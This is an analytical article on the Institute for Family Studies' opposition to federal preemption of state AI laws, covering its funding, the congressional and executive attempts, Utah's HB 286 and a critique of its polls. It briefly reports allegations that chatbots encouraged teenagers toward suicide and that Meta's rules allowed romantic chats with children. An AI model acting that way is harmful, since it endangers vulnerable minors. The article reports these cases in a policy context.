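# The Institute for Family Studies and the campaign against federal preemption of state AI laws

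## The institute and the federal attempts to block state AI laws

The Institute for Family Studies (IFS) is a socially conservative American think tank that studies marriage, fertility and child-rearing and argues for policies to strengthen them. Since 2025 it has also campaigned against federal preemption of state AI laws, in which federal law would override states' own rules on artificial intelligence. Republican leaders in Congress and the Trump administration have attempted preemption several times, by several routes. By early December 2026 none of the attempts had become a statute.

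IFS was founded in 2009 and is based in Charlottesville, Virginia. According to InfluenceWatch's *Institute for Family Studies (IFS)*, a profile in a conservative-run database of non-profits, it was called the Ridge Foundation until 2013, and its first president was the sociologist Brad Wilcox. It is small, with revenue of about $288,000 in 2012 and $1.37 million in 2023. Most of its output has been research on family structure, covering divorce, cohabitation, birth rates, and the case that children do better with two married parents. Technology is now one of its four programs, according to the institute's *Something Has Gone Wrong With The Family*. The others cover marriage, raising birth rates, and the "success sequence", the idea that finishing school, working and marrying before having children keeps people out of poverty.

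### From smartphones to AI

The institute's technology work began in 2022 as a joint campaign for state laws with the Ethics and Public Policy Center, a conservative think tank in Washington. The two groups wrote a brief for state legislators with five policy ideas, starting with age checks for social media. Daily Citizen's *Pro-Family Think Tanks Offer Smart Policy Ideas Protecting Children from Big Tech* covered the brief approvingly. In May 2024 the Heritage Foundation (2024), the largest conservative think tank, gave each partner a $50,000 prize. Heritage listed plans to use the money for similar work on parental consent laws, age verification for pornography sites, model policies for smartphones and app stores, and rules to keep phones out of schools.

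Michael Toscano, then the executive director of IFS, claimed at the time that the campaign had led to more than a dozen laws across the country. He was assessing his own campaign, and many legislators were moving against social media in those years without IFS's help. Still, outsiders gave IFS some of the credit. IFS's *Family First Technology Initiative* quotes Bloomberg as saying that at least nine states had adopted the institute's social media recommendations.

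This work is now part of the institute's Family First Technology Initiative, whose job is to write reports and model policies on how new technologies, including AI, affect family life. Toscano left the post of executive director to run the initiative, and he is the only researcher on its page. Jared Hayden and Daniel Cochrane also write about AI for the institute, mainly on policy, as do Ken Burchfiel, Grant Bailey and Lyman Stone, mainly on survey data. Stone is a demographer better known for his work on birth rates.

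In *Putting Family First in Technology*, an Institute for Family Studies (IFS) interview, Toscano called for a federal age-verification law with stronger enforcement. But IFS's victories were state laws, so a federal ban on state legislation in the related field of AI was bound to get its attention.

### Who pays for the work

American charities publish their income but do not have to name their donors publicly, so most of what outsiders can learn about IFS's funding comes from the funders' own filings. Grantable's *The Institute for Family Studies* compiles these filings and lists $1.1 million in grants from eleven funders between 2020 and 2024. The largest funders were the Vine and Branches Foundation, which gave $300,000, and the Diana Davis Spencer Foundation, which gave $250,000, including $150,000 for work on teen mental health. None of the listed grants mentions AI.

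The list has large gaps, however. It omits the Bradley Foundation, an established funder of conservative causes, which InfluenceWatch reports gave IFS $50,000 to $150,000 a year. IFS's revenue over those five years totals about $6 million, using InfluenceWatch's figures and, for 2024, the $1.7 million given in Lucidodata's *The Institute for Family Studies*. Grantable's eleven funders account for less than a fifth of that total.

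One grant does concern AI. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) is a non-profit that campaigns for tighter control of advanced AI and became widely known for its 2023 open letter calling for a pause in training the largest models. Its grant page, *Institute for Family Studies* (2026), lists $550,000 for a project named "Pro-Family, Pro-Human AI", equal to about a third of IFS's 2024 revenue. FLI published the page in July 2026, but the same project appears in its *2025 Grants*, which dates the award to the year the preemption fight began. FLI gives no month, so the award may have come before or after the first round of that fight. The grant's stated purpose is to guide AI development to protect human and family interests, and it does not mention preemption or state law. The initiative's own page credits the Heritage prize and no other funder.

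This matters because people on the right disagree about money of this kind. In November 2025 David Sacks, at the time President Trump's AI adviser, argued that public distrust of AI was manufactured. Fortune (2025) reported that he relied on research by Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who traces much of the funding for groups favoring strict AI regulation to a few donors in effective altruism, a movement that tries to calculate where charity does the most good and direct it there. Two of the donors she names have close ties to FLI: Jaan Tallinn, a founder of Skype, helped start it, and Vitalik Buterin, who created the cryptocurrency Ethereum, gave it most of its endowment. A later and much angrier article, The Dossier's *Astroturf and EA Dollars*, does not mention IFS but accuses FLI of helping a group called Humans First pass off an effective-altruist project as a conservative grassroots movement.

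IFS was pressing states to regulate technology in 2022, so FLI's money cannot be the reason it came to favor such laws. The money could easily be the reason IFS can afford to do so much work on AI.

### Preemption, reconciliation and the Byrd rule

Under the US Constitution, valid federal law prevails over state law. Congress can preempt state law expressly, by stating what states may not do, or a court can find that a state law conflicts with a federal scheme and must give way. A federal standard can be a ceiling, which stops states from going further, or a floor, which sets a minimum and lets stronger state protections stand (floor preemption). The proposed ten-year ban (the moratorium) was cruder than either, since it would have stopped states from enforcing their AI laws without putting any federal rules in their place.

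Supporters of preemption say that differing state laws are confusing and costly for companies that sell the same product in every state. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology trade group, counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025 and 131 enacted, as reported in Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The number enacted is more relevant, because bills that don't pass impose no legal requirements.

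Preemption is hard to pass because most legislation needs 60 of the 100 senators to end debate, and Republicans held 53 seats in 2025. The Senate can pass budget bills by simple majority under a special procedure called reconciliation, but the Byrd rule, named after Senator Robert Byrd, is meant to keep other policy out of such bills. Any senator may object to a provision that does not change federal spending or revenue, or whose effect on the budget is merely incidental to its real purpose. The Senate's parliamentarian advises on whether the objection is valid, and if it is, keeping the provision takes 60 votes. A bare ban on state AI laws is clearly open to such an objection.

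### The attempts, May 2025 to July 2026

The House passed the reconciliation bill, the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, on 22 May 2025 by a single vote. Its moratorium would have barred states and localities for ten years from enforcing laws that regulate AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems. It exempted laws that ease the use of AI and general laws that treat AI like anything else.

To satisfy the Byrd rule, Senate Republicans made the ban a condition of federal funding. States that wanted certain funds from BEAD (Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment), a $42 billion federal broadband program, would have to refrain from enforcing their AI laws. Later drafts attached the condition to $500 million in new funding, and a last-minute compromise shortened the moratorium to five years and exempted some child-safety laws. The compromise fell apart within about a day. On 1 July the Senate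 voted 99 to 1 to strip the moratorium from the bill. The margin somewhat overstates the opposition, because by then the provision was certain to lose and even Ted Cruz, who had written the Senate version, voted to remove it.

Supporters of preemption next tried to add it to the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual defense policy bill, which Congress treats as must-pass. *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks* (Alvarez, 2025) dates the first reports of this plan to 17 November 2025. Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, led the effort, and Trump backed it the following day with a demand for "one Federal Standard". *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (Quinlan, 2025) described Republicans as again seeking support for the language. They did not get enough. Scalise conceded in early December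 that the provision would not go into the defense bill, and the final text omitted it.

Trump then acted alone, issuing an executive order on 11 December 2025 that told the attorney general to set up a task force solely to contest state AI laws in court. The order also cut off states with "onerous" AI rules from BEAD's non-deployment funds, the money left over once a state has paid for its network construction. State laws stay in force under the order unless judges strike them down, but states risk losing the money in the meantime. In Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), Alan Butler, who heads the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, argues that a president has no power to eliminate state laws.

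The Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI both sued over Colorado's 2024 AI Act, but on 14 May 2026, before any court had ruled, the governor signed a replacement built around notices to consumers. EPIC complained that the new version removed many safety and testing requirements. It is hard to judge how far the lawsuits caused this retreat, because Colorado's politicians had been trying to amend or delay the act well before the order. MultiState's *White House Campaign Against State AI Legislation Gains Momentum in 2026* describes how the administration also directly pressured Republican allies in Florida and Utah.

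On 20 March 2026 the White House published a nonbinding legislative framework asking Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". On 1 July the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) voted 2 to 0 to seek comment on a proposed policy statement. Under the statement's theory, a federal regulatory scheme implicitly preempts a state law like Colorado's wherever the two conflict. EPIC replied that the FTC has no authority to preempt state law.

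Meanwhile, the proposals in Congress were getting narrower. On 4 June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act. It would have barred state and local laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years, in the wording given by eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance*. Unlike the moratorium, it targeted rules for developers, who build AI systems, much more than rules for deployers, who put them to use. It also offered federal rules in exchange. FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* lists transparency requirements for the most advanced models, reporting of serious safety incidents, protection for whistleblowers and independent verification bodies. One safety group complained in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes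 three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) that the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

Seven weeks later, on 23 July, the two sponsors introduced the part about advanced models as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act. It applies only to developers who train models with more than 10^26 computing operations, which in practice means a handful of companies. It would bar states from placing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers for risk transparency, third-party audits and incident reporting. The bill expressly preserves generally applicable law, rules for deployers and users, protections for minors, and the states' own purchasing rules. The House moratorium of May 2025 would have blocked nearly every state law written specifically to restrict AI, while this bill would leave most of them in place, including the kind that IFS cares about most.

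### After the midterms

Democrats won the November 2026 elections and will control both chambers of Congress from January (Smith, 2026). In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith expects the patchwork of state AI laws to survive the change but thinks a federal standard has become possible.

The FRONTIER Act has already changed along with the politics. On 19 November Trahan published a section-by-section summary of a revised version that replaces its preemption clause with floor preemption, which would override state laws only if they are less protective than the federal bill. Broadband Breakfast reported that the full text had not been published as of 29 November, so nobody outside the drafting yet knows who would decide whether a state law is "more protective", or by what test. For the industry, a floor may also defeat the purpose of preemption, since companies would still face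 a different rule in every state that chose to go further.

States have continued to pass AI laws. Connecticut enacted a broad one in 2026 after Governor Ned Lamont declined CCIA's request to veto it. The December 2025 order remains in force, but neither its task force nor the FTC's theory has yet led a court to rule that a state AI law is preempted. Any bill a Democratic Congress passes will need Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in both chambers to override his veto.

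## The child-safety argument and the case for state laws

IFS opposes preemption mainly to protect children. In its view, chatbots are already harming them, and the states have responded with laws while Congress has done very little. If Congress blocks the state laws before writing its own, nobody will hold the companies to account in the meantime. As a precedent, IFS points to 1996, when Congress shielded internet companies from many lawsuits, a decision it thinks has harmed children ever since.

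Toscano and Hayden addressed Republicans in *Republicans Must Say No to the AI Regulation Moratorium* (2025), an Institute for Family Studies article that Newsweek published on 17 June 2025, two weeks before the Senate vote. They wrote that Trump's return to office had raised hopes of a "human-first" technology policy, but that the party was slipping back into "old libertarian habits" of deferring to Big Tech. Tech Oversight (2025), which campaigns against large technology companies, circulated their central principle that innovation should never come "at the expense of the family or the human person", however much it helps the economy or national security. Taken literally, this means that no amount of growth could justify such harm, but most of their argument doesn't need so strong a claim. In a second article, for Compact magazine, they maintained that the country could have AI innovation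 without sacrificing other goods.

### The harm to children

IFS repeatedly cites the deaths of two teenagers. Sewell Setzer III, 14, took his own life after becoming attached to a Character.AI companion chatbot, which is designed to act as a friend or romantic partner. Adam Raine, 16, died by suicide after confiding in ChatGPT. Toscano and Hayden wrote in Deseret News in September 2025 that ChatGPT had "actively assisted" Raine in planning his death.

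IFS presents the families' allegations in lawsuits as established fact. IFS's *Four 'C'heers for the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act* mentions that Character.AI settled with Setzer's mother. Because of the settlement, no jury decided whether the chatbot caused her son's death.

The evidence about Meta is firmer because it doesn't depend on knowing why somebody died. The company's internal rules allowed its chatbots to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual". According to PC Gamer, Meta confirmed to Reuters that the document was authentic, but called the passages erroneous and inconsistent with its policies, and removed them. Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, complained in a letter released by his office (2025) that Meta had retracted the rules only after they became public.

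Kevin Frazier of the Abundance Institute, a Utah think tank, disputes the diagnosis. In KSL's *Deadly AI relationships with children* he argued that market pressure makes companies improve their products quickly, and that bills of this kind blame AI for much deeper mental health problems among the young. He has a point about causes, since IFS itself reports that a third of teenagers use chatbots daily, and among so many users some would die by suicide whatever the chatbots did. A handful of cases can't show whether chatbots raise the number of suicides. But the case for a safety rule doesn't rest entirely on that number, because a product that encourages a suicidal child is defective even if such children are rare. Meta changed its rules after a journalist asked about them, which is not quite the same as responding to market pressure.

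### Congress, the states and Section 230

IFS is right that the states acted first. *Patchwork or Consensus* (Hayden, 2026), an April policy memo from IFS, counts ten chatbot laws in eight states between 2023 and 2025. California and New York require companies to have procedures for users who express suicidal thoughts. New Hampshire imposes criminal and civil liability when a chatbot encourages a child toward sexual conduct, drugs, self-harm or violence.

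Congress has taken some action. The Take It Down Act of 2025 made it a federal crime to publish sexual deepfakes of real people without their consent. *Understanding the Debate Over Online Child Safety* (Miller, 2026) reported in July that the House had passed a bipartisan package on children's online safety, which still needed Senate approval. *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (Levy, 2026) described Congress as stalled on AI regulation more generally while states continued to act on chatbots and children.

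Many supporters of preemption have since accepted that blocking state laws without replacing them was a mistake. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The White House AI Framework Represents Real Progress* (2026), which welcomed the administration's plan, described the consensus that followed the moratorium fight as "no federal AI preemption without a corresponding national framework". IFS had largely won this part of the argument by then, but there was still no agreement on what the framework should contain.

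Supporters of preemption also argue that it is urgent. Frazier and Adam Thierer, an analyst at the free-market R Street Institute, warned in an article quoted by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, that the growing number of state bills could hold back American AI just as competition with China intensifies. Toscano and Hayden replied in Compact that national security doesn't require sacrificing families to corporate power. That is more a statement of priorities than an answer, because it doesn't address whether state laws actually slow the companies down. A better reply would distinguish between kinds of state law. Rules on how the leading developers build and test their most advanced models could plausibly affect a race with China, but it is much harder to see how requiring therapy chatbots in Utah to label their advertisements would.

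As a precedent, IFS cites Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which protects online services from liability for what their users post. Toscano and Hayden argue in Compact that Congress passed it before anyone had seen a smartphone or a modern social network, and that it then shielded those products from "any liability whatsoever" for addiction, sextortion and depression among the young. Their point about timing is good, because Congress could not foresee the industry the law would govern, and the law is still in force thirty years later.

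The comparison with Section 230 is weaker on what the moratorium would have done. Section 230 gives companies a defense in court, whereas the moratorium exempted general laws, so an ordinary negligence or product-liability suit, like the one Setzer's mother brought, would probably have survived. The moratorium would also have expired after ten years, while Section 230 has no expiration date. The phrase "any liability whatsoever" overstates even Section 230's protection, since IFS's own *Four 'C'heers* reports that a California jury held Meta and Google liable in 2026 for designing products that fed children's compulsive use.

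### Which laws the moratorium would have blocked

Toscano and Hayden's main example in Compact was a 2025 Utah law on mental-health chatbots. Route Fifty's *Deepfakes, policing, mental health and more* (2025) describes its terms. A chatbot may not advertise to users during a conversation unless it clearly labels the ad, and the company may not use what people disclose to tailor ads. The chatbot must also remind users that it isn't human. The state's consumer protection division can fine the company $2,500 for each offense.

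IFS was right that the House moratorium would have blocked this Utah law. The moratorium exempted generally applicable laws and criminal penalties, but Utah's law applies only to AI and relies on fines and other civil penalties.

The moratorium would also have blocked most rules that require chatbots to disclose that they are AI. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, opposed the moratorium. Her *Summary of AI Moratorium Provisions and Impacts on State Laws* lists Utah's 2024 disclosure law among those that states could no longer have enforced. California's companion chatbot law, which requires disclosure at regular intervals, passed after the moratorium had failed, but a ten-year ban would have covered it too. New Hampshire could have kept its criminal penalties for chatbots that endanger children but would have lost the civil ones.

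The House text made an exception for criminal laws, so warnings that it would preempt deepfake bans in general were exaggerated. Hayden counts 26 state laws since 2023 against AI-generated child sexual abuse material and 29 against sexual deepfakes, and most of the 29 create criminal penalties. A spokesperson told IAPP that the House committee had added the exception after talking to consumer protection groups, partly so that states could keep enforcing laws on child sexual abuse material. Even Cantwell, who had every reason to make the damage look large, accepted that criminal deepfake laws would survive. Victims would, however, have lost some of their rights to sue.

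According to ARI (2025), an advocacy group that opposed the moratorium, the Senate's draft of 5 June 2025 dropped the criminal exception, so even criminal bans were at risk in states that took the broadband money. The later five-year compromise would have exempted laws on child online safety and child sexual abuse material, but only if they did not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems.

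*The AI Moratorium*, a legal analysis by Arnold and Bullock (2025) for the Institute for Law & AI, argued that this condition would defeat the exemption. A law written about AI puts nearly all of its burden on AI, so the laws that most needed protection were the most likely to fail the test. The R Street Institute's *The Blackburn-Cruz AI Regulatory Pause Compromise Offers a Path Forward* rejected that reading and predicted that states would stretch the exemption to pass new rules. On either view, courts would have had to decide how far the exemption reached, and Arnold and Bullock expected companies to be able to sue any state that tried to enforce its law.

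### Counting the patchwork

David Sacks has described the states as heading in fifty different directions, citing some 1,200 AI bills introduced in 2026. IFS answered in Hayden's April memo, which begins with figures from *An Analysis of 2025 State AI Laws & Federal Preemption* (2025), by MultiState, a firm that tracks state legislation. Of 1,136 AI-related bills in 2025, states enacted 136, or 12%. Only 26 of those put a mandate on private developers or deployers. The other 110 mostly regulated government's own use of AI, dealt with deepfakes, or imposed no requirements, as with funding for AI education. Sixteen of the 26 applied to deployers, and most were narrow, including five on healthcare and three on chatbots.

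Hayden then looked at 276 laws that states enacted from 2023 to 2025 and found that 33 of them, also 12%, contained rules specifically for developers or deployers. Only twelve states had passed such laws.

The 2025 totals nearly match CCIA's and are a fair answer to Sacks, who was counting bills. The figure of 33 is less reliable because it depends on what counts as regulating a developer or deployer. The same memo lists 69 consumer-protection laws in 28 states, many of which, according to the memo, create liability for people who develop or use AI. The memo's web version lists 24 laws in 13 states on high-risk automated decisions, while Hayden's footnoted version lists 26 in 14.

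A bigger problem is that a count gives every law the same weight. California's SB 53, a 2025 law, requires developers of the largest AI models to report on their safety practices. A company that sells one model everywhere can't easily comply in only one state, so a single law in a large state can bind it nationwide. A low count therefore doesn't rebut the argument, which MultiState attributes to Republicans, that Democrats in California and Colorado can dictate a "de facto national standard" this way.

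However, this complaint is hard to reconcile with the complaint about a patchwork. If California sets the rule for everybody, companies face one rule they dislike rather than fifty that conflict. That may well be a reason to want Congress to decide instead, but it's an argument more about who should govern and how strictly than about confusion from conflicting rules.

The cost argument is stronger for small companies. Thierer told a House committee that differing definitions, compliance requirements and liability threats would decimate "Little Tech". Large firms can hire lawyers for each state, but a startup often can't. Some Democrats share this worry, including Jared Polis, the governor who signed Colorado's AI Act and who supported the moratorium. Hayden concedes that the state laws don't all use the same definitions and language, but replies that they show a consensus because Americans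 want transparency, safety, accountability and human control. However, a company has to comply with a law's wording, and two states that share a concern can still write incompatible rules. Settling the matter would require comparing the laws to see whether a small firm could obey all of them at a reasonable cost. Hayden's memo sorts them by subject but doesn't make that comparison.

His claim about what Americans want is also weakly supported. He treats the laws as evidence of public preferences, even though he admits that lobbying shapes which bills pass.

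### The federal law IFS would accept

IFS does not reject all preemption. In his memo, Hayden calls it a normal part of American law and accepts that a "properly tailored" version could be useful. He objects to the breadth of the earlier attempts, which he thinks would very likely have overridden existing state laws on social media as well.

His preferred model is the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act, a draft by Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, which she had not yet introduced when he wrote. It uses floor preemption for child and consumer protection. Blackburn told IFS that she wanted "one federal rulebook" to solve the patchwork, but floor preemption would not create one because states could still set stricter rules.

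The draft, as Cochrane and Toscano describe it in *Four 'C'heers*, would ban AI companions for minors, end Section 230 after two years, require outside audits of AI systems for political bias, and impose a duty of care on internet platforms used by children. IFS's enthusiasm for it suggests that IFS cares more about strict rules than about states' rights, and defends the states because they are the ones passing such rules. A president who favors light regulation would be unlikely to sign a bill this strict. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, an article for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) sees the threat of a veto as a chance to steer the new Congress toward milder regulation.

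IFS cares most about two remedies, and it has found wide support for both in its polls. One is a right for families to sue AI companies over harm to their children. Blackburn's draft would allow this through a federal product-liability standard covering defective design and failure to warn. The other is a duty of loyalty, which would require companies to design chatbots for the user's welfare, much as doctors and lawyers must serve their patients and clients. This goes further than a duty of care, which only requires reasonable steps to prevent harm. A company that profits from keeping a lonely teenager talking might take every reasonable precaution against self-harm and still breach a duty of loyalty. Courts would find this duty harder to apply to chatbot companies than to doctors, because they have almost no experience deciding what such companies owe their users.

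*Building a Family-first Digital Economy* (Cochrane, 2026) has since proposed a collective remedy too, in which families and communities could form associations to bargain over their data with technology companies.

The bans raise a free-speech problem. To keep minors away from AI companions, a company has to find out which users are minors. A column in Reason, a libertarian magazine, objected that the bill behind Blackburn's ban would freeze every user's account until the user proved their age, for instance with government ID or biometric data, which could link each conversation to a named person. Adults would no longer be able to talk anonymously about private matters. The R Street Institute's *AI Preemption in Exchange for Unconstitutional Online Safety Bills* urged technology companies in June 2026 to refuse a reported deal that would trade such bills for preemption.

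IFS can cite *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton*, the 2025 decision in which the Supreme Court upheld age checks on pornography sites. But that case concerned sexual material that states may keep from minors. Much of a companion chatbot's output is ordinary conversation, so a ban on companion chatbots is much harder to defend than a ban on sexual chat with children.

### Utah's HB 286 and the promised exemption

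Supporters of preemption also answered IFS more simply, by saying they would leave child-safety laws alone. The Institute for Family Studies' *Utah Poll* (2026) says the White House made this clear when Trump signed the December 2025 order. The written commitment was narrower. The order said the administration's recommendations to Congress should not propose preempting state child-safety laws, but it put no such limit on the task force that would sue states. The March 2026 framework did follow through, and the law firm Steptoe lists child-safety laws among those the framework would preserve.

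Utah tested the promise in February 2026 with HB 286, a bill by the Republican state representative Doug Fiefia that would have required the companies building the most advanced models to publish safety and child-protection plans. It also covered incident reporting and whistleblowers. The bill gave families no right to sue, according to the Washington Examiner opinion article *Why is the White House trying to kill common-sense AI legislation*, so it lacked one of the two remedies IFS most wants. On 12 February the White House sent a memo, *Opposition to Utah HB 286* (2026), to Utah's Senate majority leader, Kirk Cullimore. Its entire argument was one sentence, in which the White House declared itself "categorically opposed" to an "unfixable bill that goes against the Administration's AI Agenda".

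The bill died, and Melissa McKay, a Utah child-safety advocate who had supported it, blamed the confusion that the memo created (Axios, *White House puts red state AI laws under scrutiny*, 2026). Fifty Republican state lawmakers wrote to Trump in protest, and the White House did not respond directly to Axios's questions about their letter. IFS accused the White House of reneging on a compromise with its own voters (Deseret News, 2026).

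The White House has said very little about its reasons. An unnamed official told NPR that the White House had never told a state it could not enact child-safety protections, but did not comment specifically on the memo (*Trump wants a deadlocked Congress to move on AI*, 2026).

The best defense of the White House is that HB 286 was only partly a child-safety bill. Axios' *Utah billboards call out David Sacks over AI bill* (2026) noted that the bill echoed the California law Sacks had criticized. IFS's own article defended the bill partly on the grounds that AI might escape human control or help bad actors do great damage, which has little to do with companion chatbots. Cullimore thought the bill might conflict with the order and needed work so that it did not dictate how companies develop their models. Cabrera's *As White House blocks Utah AI bill, other chatbot and deepfake regulations*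 (2026) reported that narrower Utah bills on companion chatbots and deepfakes kept advancing.

The exemption probably covers laws about how a chatbot treats a child, but not bills that also regulate frontier developers. This would make the promise narrower than IFS understood it, though not worthless. But this defense does not explain why the White House called the bill "unfixable". If it objected only to the frontier provisions, it could have asked Utah to remove them and keep the child-protection plans. It offered no amendment, and the child-safety provisions failed along with the rest of the bill.

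Fiefia later unseated a state senator, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The administration's opposition evidently did not end his career, although one race can't show how many voters cared about the bill.

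## What the institute's polls measured

IFS also argues that voters, including many who voted for Trump, dislike preemption. It published five polls on AI policy between June 2025 and May 2026. YouGov, which surveys a large panel of volunteers online, ran four of them. A different company ran the largest, which included extra interviews in Florida, Kentucky, Louisiana, Michigan, Tennessee and Utah.

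| Date of survey | Sample | What IFS asked | Overall result | Trump voters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 June 2025 | 763 people who voted in 2024 | Their view of "Congressional legislation that would block states from regulating A.I. for ten years" | 55% oppose, 18% support, 27% not sure | 44% oppose, about 23% support |
| September 2025 | 2,000 adults | Which Congress should put first: preventing state AI laws, or passing guardrails to protect children | 90% guardrails | 89% guardrails |
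| November 2025 | 1,000 | Their view of adding a ban on state AI regulation to "a military spending bill" | 57% oppose, 19% support, 24% not sure | 43% oppose, 25% support, 32% not sure |
| December 2025, published in January 2026 | Almost 6,200 voters | Whether states should be free to regulate the use of AI in businesses and at home | 62% yes | In Utah, 63% of Republicans yes |
| 7 May 2026 | 1,000 Americans, with results for voters | Their view of the White House vetting AI systems for safety | 82% support, 4% oppose, 14% neutral | 90% support, 3% oppose |

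### Sampling error

The size of the June sample is slightly unclear. The Institute for Family Studies' *Americans Oppose the AI Regulation Moratorium by a 3-to-1 Margin* gives it as 763, but Toscano and Stone (2026), in *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*, give it as 1,000 and don't explain the difference. YouGov probably interviewed 1,000 adults, of whom 763 had voted in 2024. IFS similarly surveyed 1,000 Americans in May 2026 and reported the results for voters. If that explains the difference, the November percentages probably also come from fewer than 1,000 people.

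For 763 respondents, the simple margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 763), or about 3.5 percentage points. If YouGov had drawn its sample at random, about 95 in 100 such polls would come within 3.5 points of the true figure. The share opposing the moratorium, reported as 55%, could then be between 51.5% and 58.5%, a majority across the whole range. The 3-to-1 ratio could be between about 2.5 to 1 and 3.7 to 1.

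The real uncertainty is larger because pollsters weight respondents to match the population, which adds error. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 1,330 adults, reports a margin of 3.5 points, where the simple formula gives 2.7. If weighting had a similar effect on the June poll, its margin would be about 4.6 points, and the low end of the range would still be just above 50%.

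The margin of error is wider for Trump voters alone, at roughly 5 points if they made up about half of the 763 respondents. The 44% of them who opposed the moratorium were therefore probably short of a majority. But opposition still exceeded support by about 21 points among Trump voters, and the margin of error on that gap is only about 8 points. The 18-point gap in November is also too large to be chance. IFS can safely claim that, when asked in these words, more Trump voters opposed preemption than supported it.

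The Institute for Family Studies' *Americans Reject AI Preemption in NDAA 3-to-1*, published in November, claims in its highlights that majorities "across parties, ages, and income levels" opposed preemption, but only a plurality of Trump voters (43%) did.

The results for age groups are even less reliable. In June, IFS reported that voters aged 18 to 34 opposed the moratorium by more than 7 to 1. In November, the same age group opposed preemption by 61% to 22%, or less than 3 to 1. The June ratio probably depended on about fifteen people who supported the moratorium, and a few more or fewer would have changed it a lot, though young voters may have changed their minds in the five months between polls.

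### The wording

The wording of IFS's questions probably matters more than sampling error. The phrase "block states from regulating" describes what preemption would take away but includes no reason to support it. That was a fair enough description of the House moratorium, which included no federal rules in exchange, but it poorly describes the later proposals that did include them.

Another opponent of the moratorium got a similar result from a different pollster. Common Sense Media's *New Poll Reveals Strong Bipartisan Opposition to Proposed Ban* (2025) reports a survey of 1,022 voters by Echelon Insights, in which 59% opposed putting the ten-year ban in the budget bill. Republicans opposed it by 50% to 31%. But some of the other questions were badly slanted. For instance, 81% agreed with a statement that "we shouldn't force states to sit on the sidelines for a full decade".

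The November question also combined two issues, preemption and attaching it to a military spending bill. Some people object to attaching unrelated policies to such a bill, whatever they think of AI, but IFS took the answers as opposition to preemption itself.

YouGov asked a simpler question of its own on 26 November 2025, five days after IFS published that poll. In YouGov's *Would you support or oppose the federal government blocking states* (2025), 14,928 adults chose among five answers, with shares of 14%, 20%, 17%, 19% and 30%. If the answers are listed in the usual order, from strong support to not sure, 34% supported blocking state AI laws and 36% opposed it. In any order with two answers for and two against, support would be at least 31% and opposition at most 50%, far from IFS's ratio of 3 to 1. YouGov surveyed all adults rather than voters, which may explain part of the gap, but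 this is the best evidence that IFS's ratio depends on how it asked the question and whom it asked.

The September poll made respondents choose between preempting state AI laws and protecting children, so it doesn't measure opposition to preemption. The Institute for Family Studies' *Americans Want A.I. Safeguards By a 9-to-1 Margin* prints the full wording. One option was preventing state AI laws that "could burden tech companies and slow industry growth". The other was guardrails to protect children from harms such as addiction, sexual exploitation and suicide. YouGov randomized the order of the options, which was good practice, but somebody who wanted Congress to protect children and also override the states would have had to pick guardrails. Only two of the 2,000 respondents answered "I don't know", whereas 27% had been unsure about the moratorium in June, when YouGov offered "not sure"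 as an answer.

IFS has since described this result in Deseret News as a choice between protecting children and "fostering tech-industry growth", without mentioning state laws. Toscano and Stone later listed the September poll among three surveys of how voters see preemption, and wrote that all three had found "overwhelming bipartisan opposition".

Voters' concern for children doesn't clearly mean they prefer state regulation to federal regulation. Mediaite's *Longtime Trump Pollster Reveals Ugly Forecast for Republicans Heading Into 2026* (2025) covered a December memo by FabrizioWard, the firm of Trump's campaign pollster Tony Fabrizio. More than 80% of voters in the firm's survey wanted a federal law requiring AI companies to take reasonable precautions to protect minors. The firm urged Republicans to back national standards and called state-by-state regulation "the minority view".

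The other three September questions are simpler, and the answers do support the remedies IFS wants. About nine in ten respondents agreed that companies should not deploy chatbots that have sexual conversations with minors, that families should be able to sue over harm to a child, and that AI companies should owe users a duty of loyalty. They did not have to weigh these measures against a drawback, such as having to prove their age to use a chatbot, so the figures are probably higher than support for an actual bill would be.

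In the January report, 62% of respondents wanted states to be free to regulate AI, but Toscano and Stone describe the question as being about the use of AI in businesses and at home. The Great American AI Act would mainly have barred state rules on how companies develop models, so a voter who wants states to regulate the use of AI could consistently want Congress to regulate its development.

The survey reached more than 500 voters in Utah. The Institute for Family Studies (IFS) reported that 63% of Republicans and 68% of Democrats there supported the states' right to regulate AI, and that majorities would fine companies for four of five kinds of harm. It concluded that HB 286, which would have made developers publish safety plans, would be popular, but the survey had no questions about the bill or such plans. IFS cited better evidence in a footnote, a Public Opinion Strategies poll that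 found 90% support for HB 286 itself.

### Polls that offered a national standard

TechNet, a technology trade group, hired Morning Consult to ask registered voters whether they would prefer a single national policy on AI development or "50 individual states mandating their own development policies". In TechNet's *National AI Attitudes Survey* (2025), which Morning Consult conducted two weeks before IFS's June poll, 71% chose the national policy and 29% chose the states. TechNet's *National Tracking Poll* (2025) found the same split in late November.

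These questions are at least as slanted as IFS's. Voters could not answer "not sure", and Morning Consult had just asked them about China winning the AI race and about the importance of a single national standard. It then showed them more statements, nearly all favoring a national standard, and repeated the question. Support for a national policy rose only to 76% in June and 75% in November, so the extra arguments changed few minds. Most of the support seems to have come from presenting the choice as one policy or fifty.

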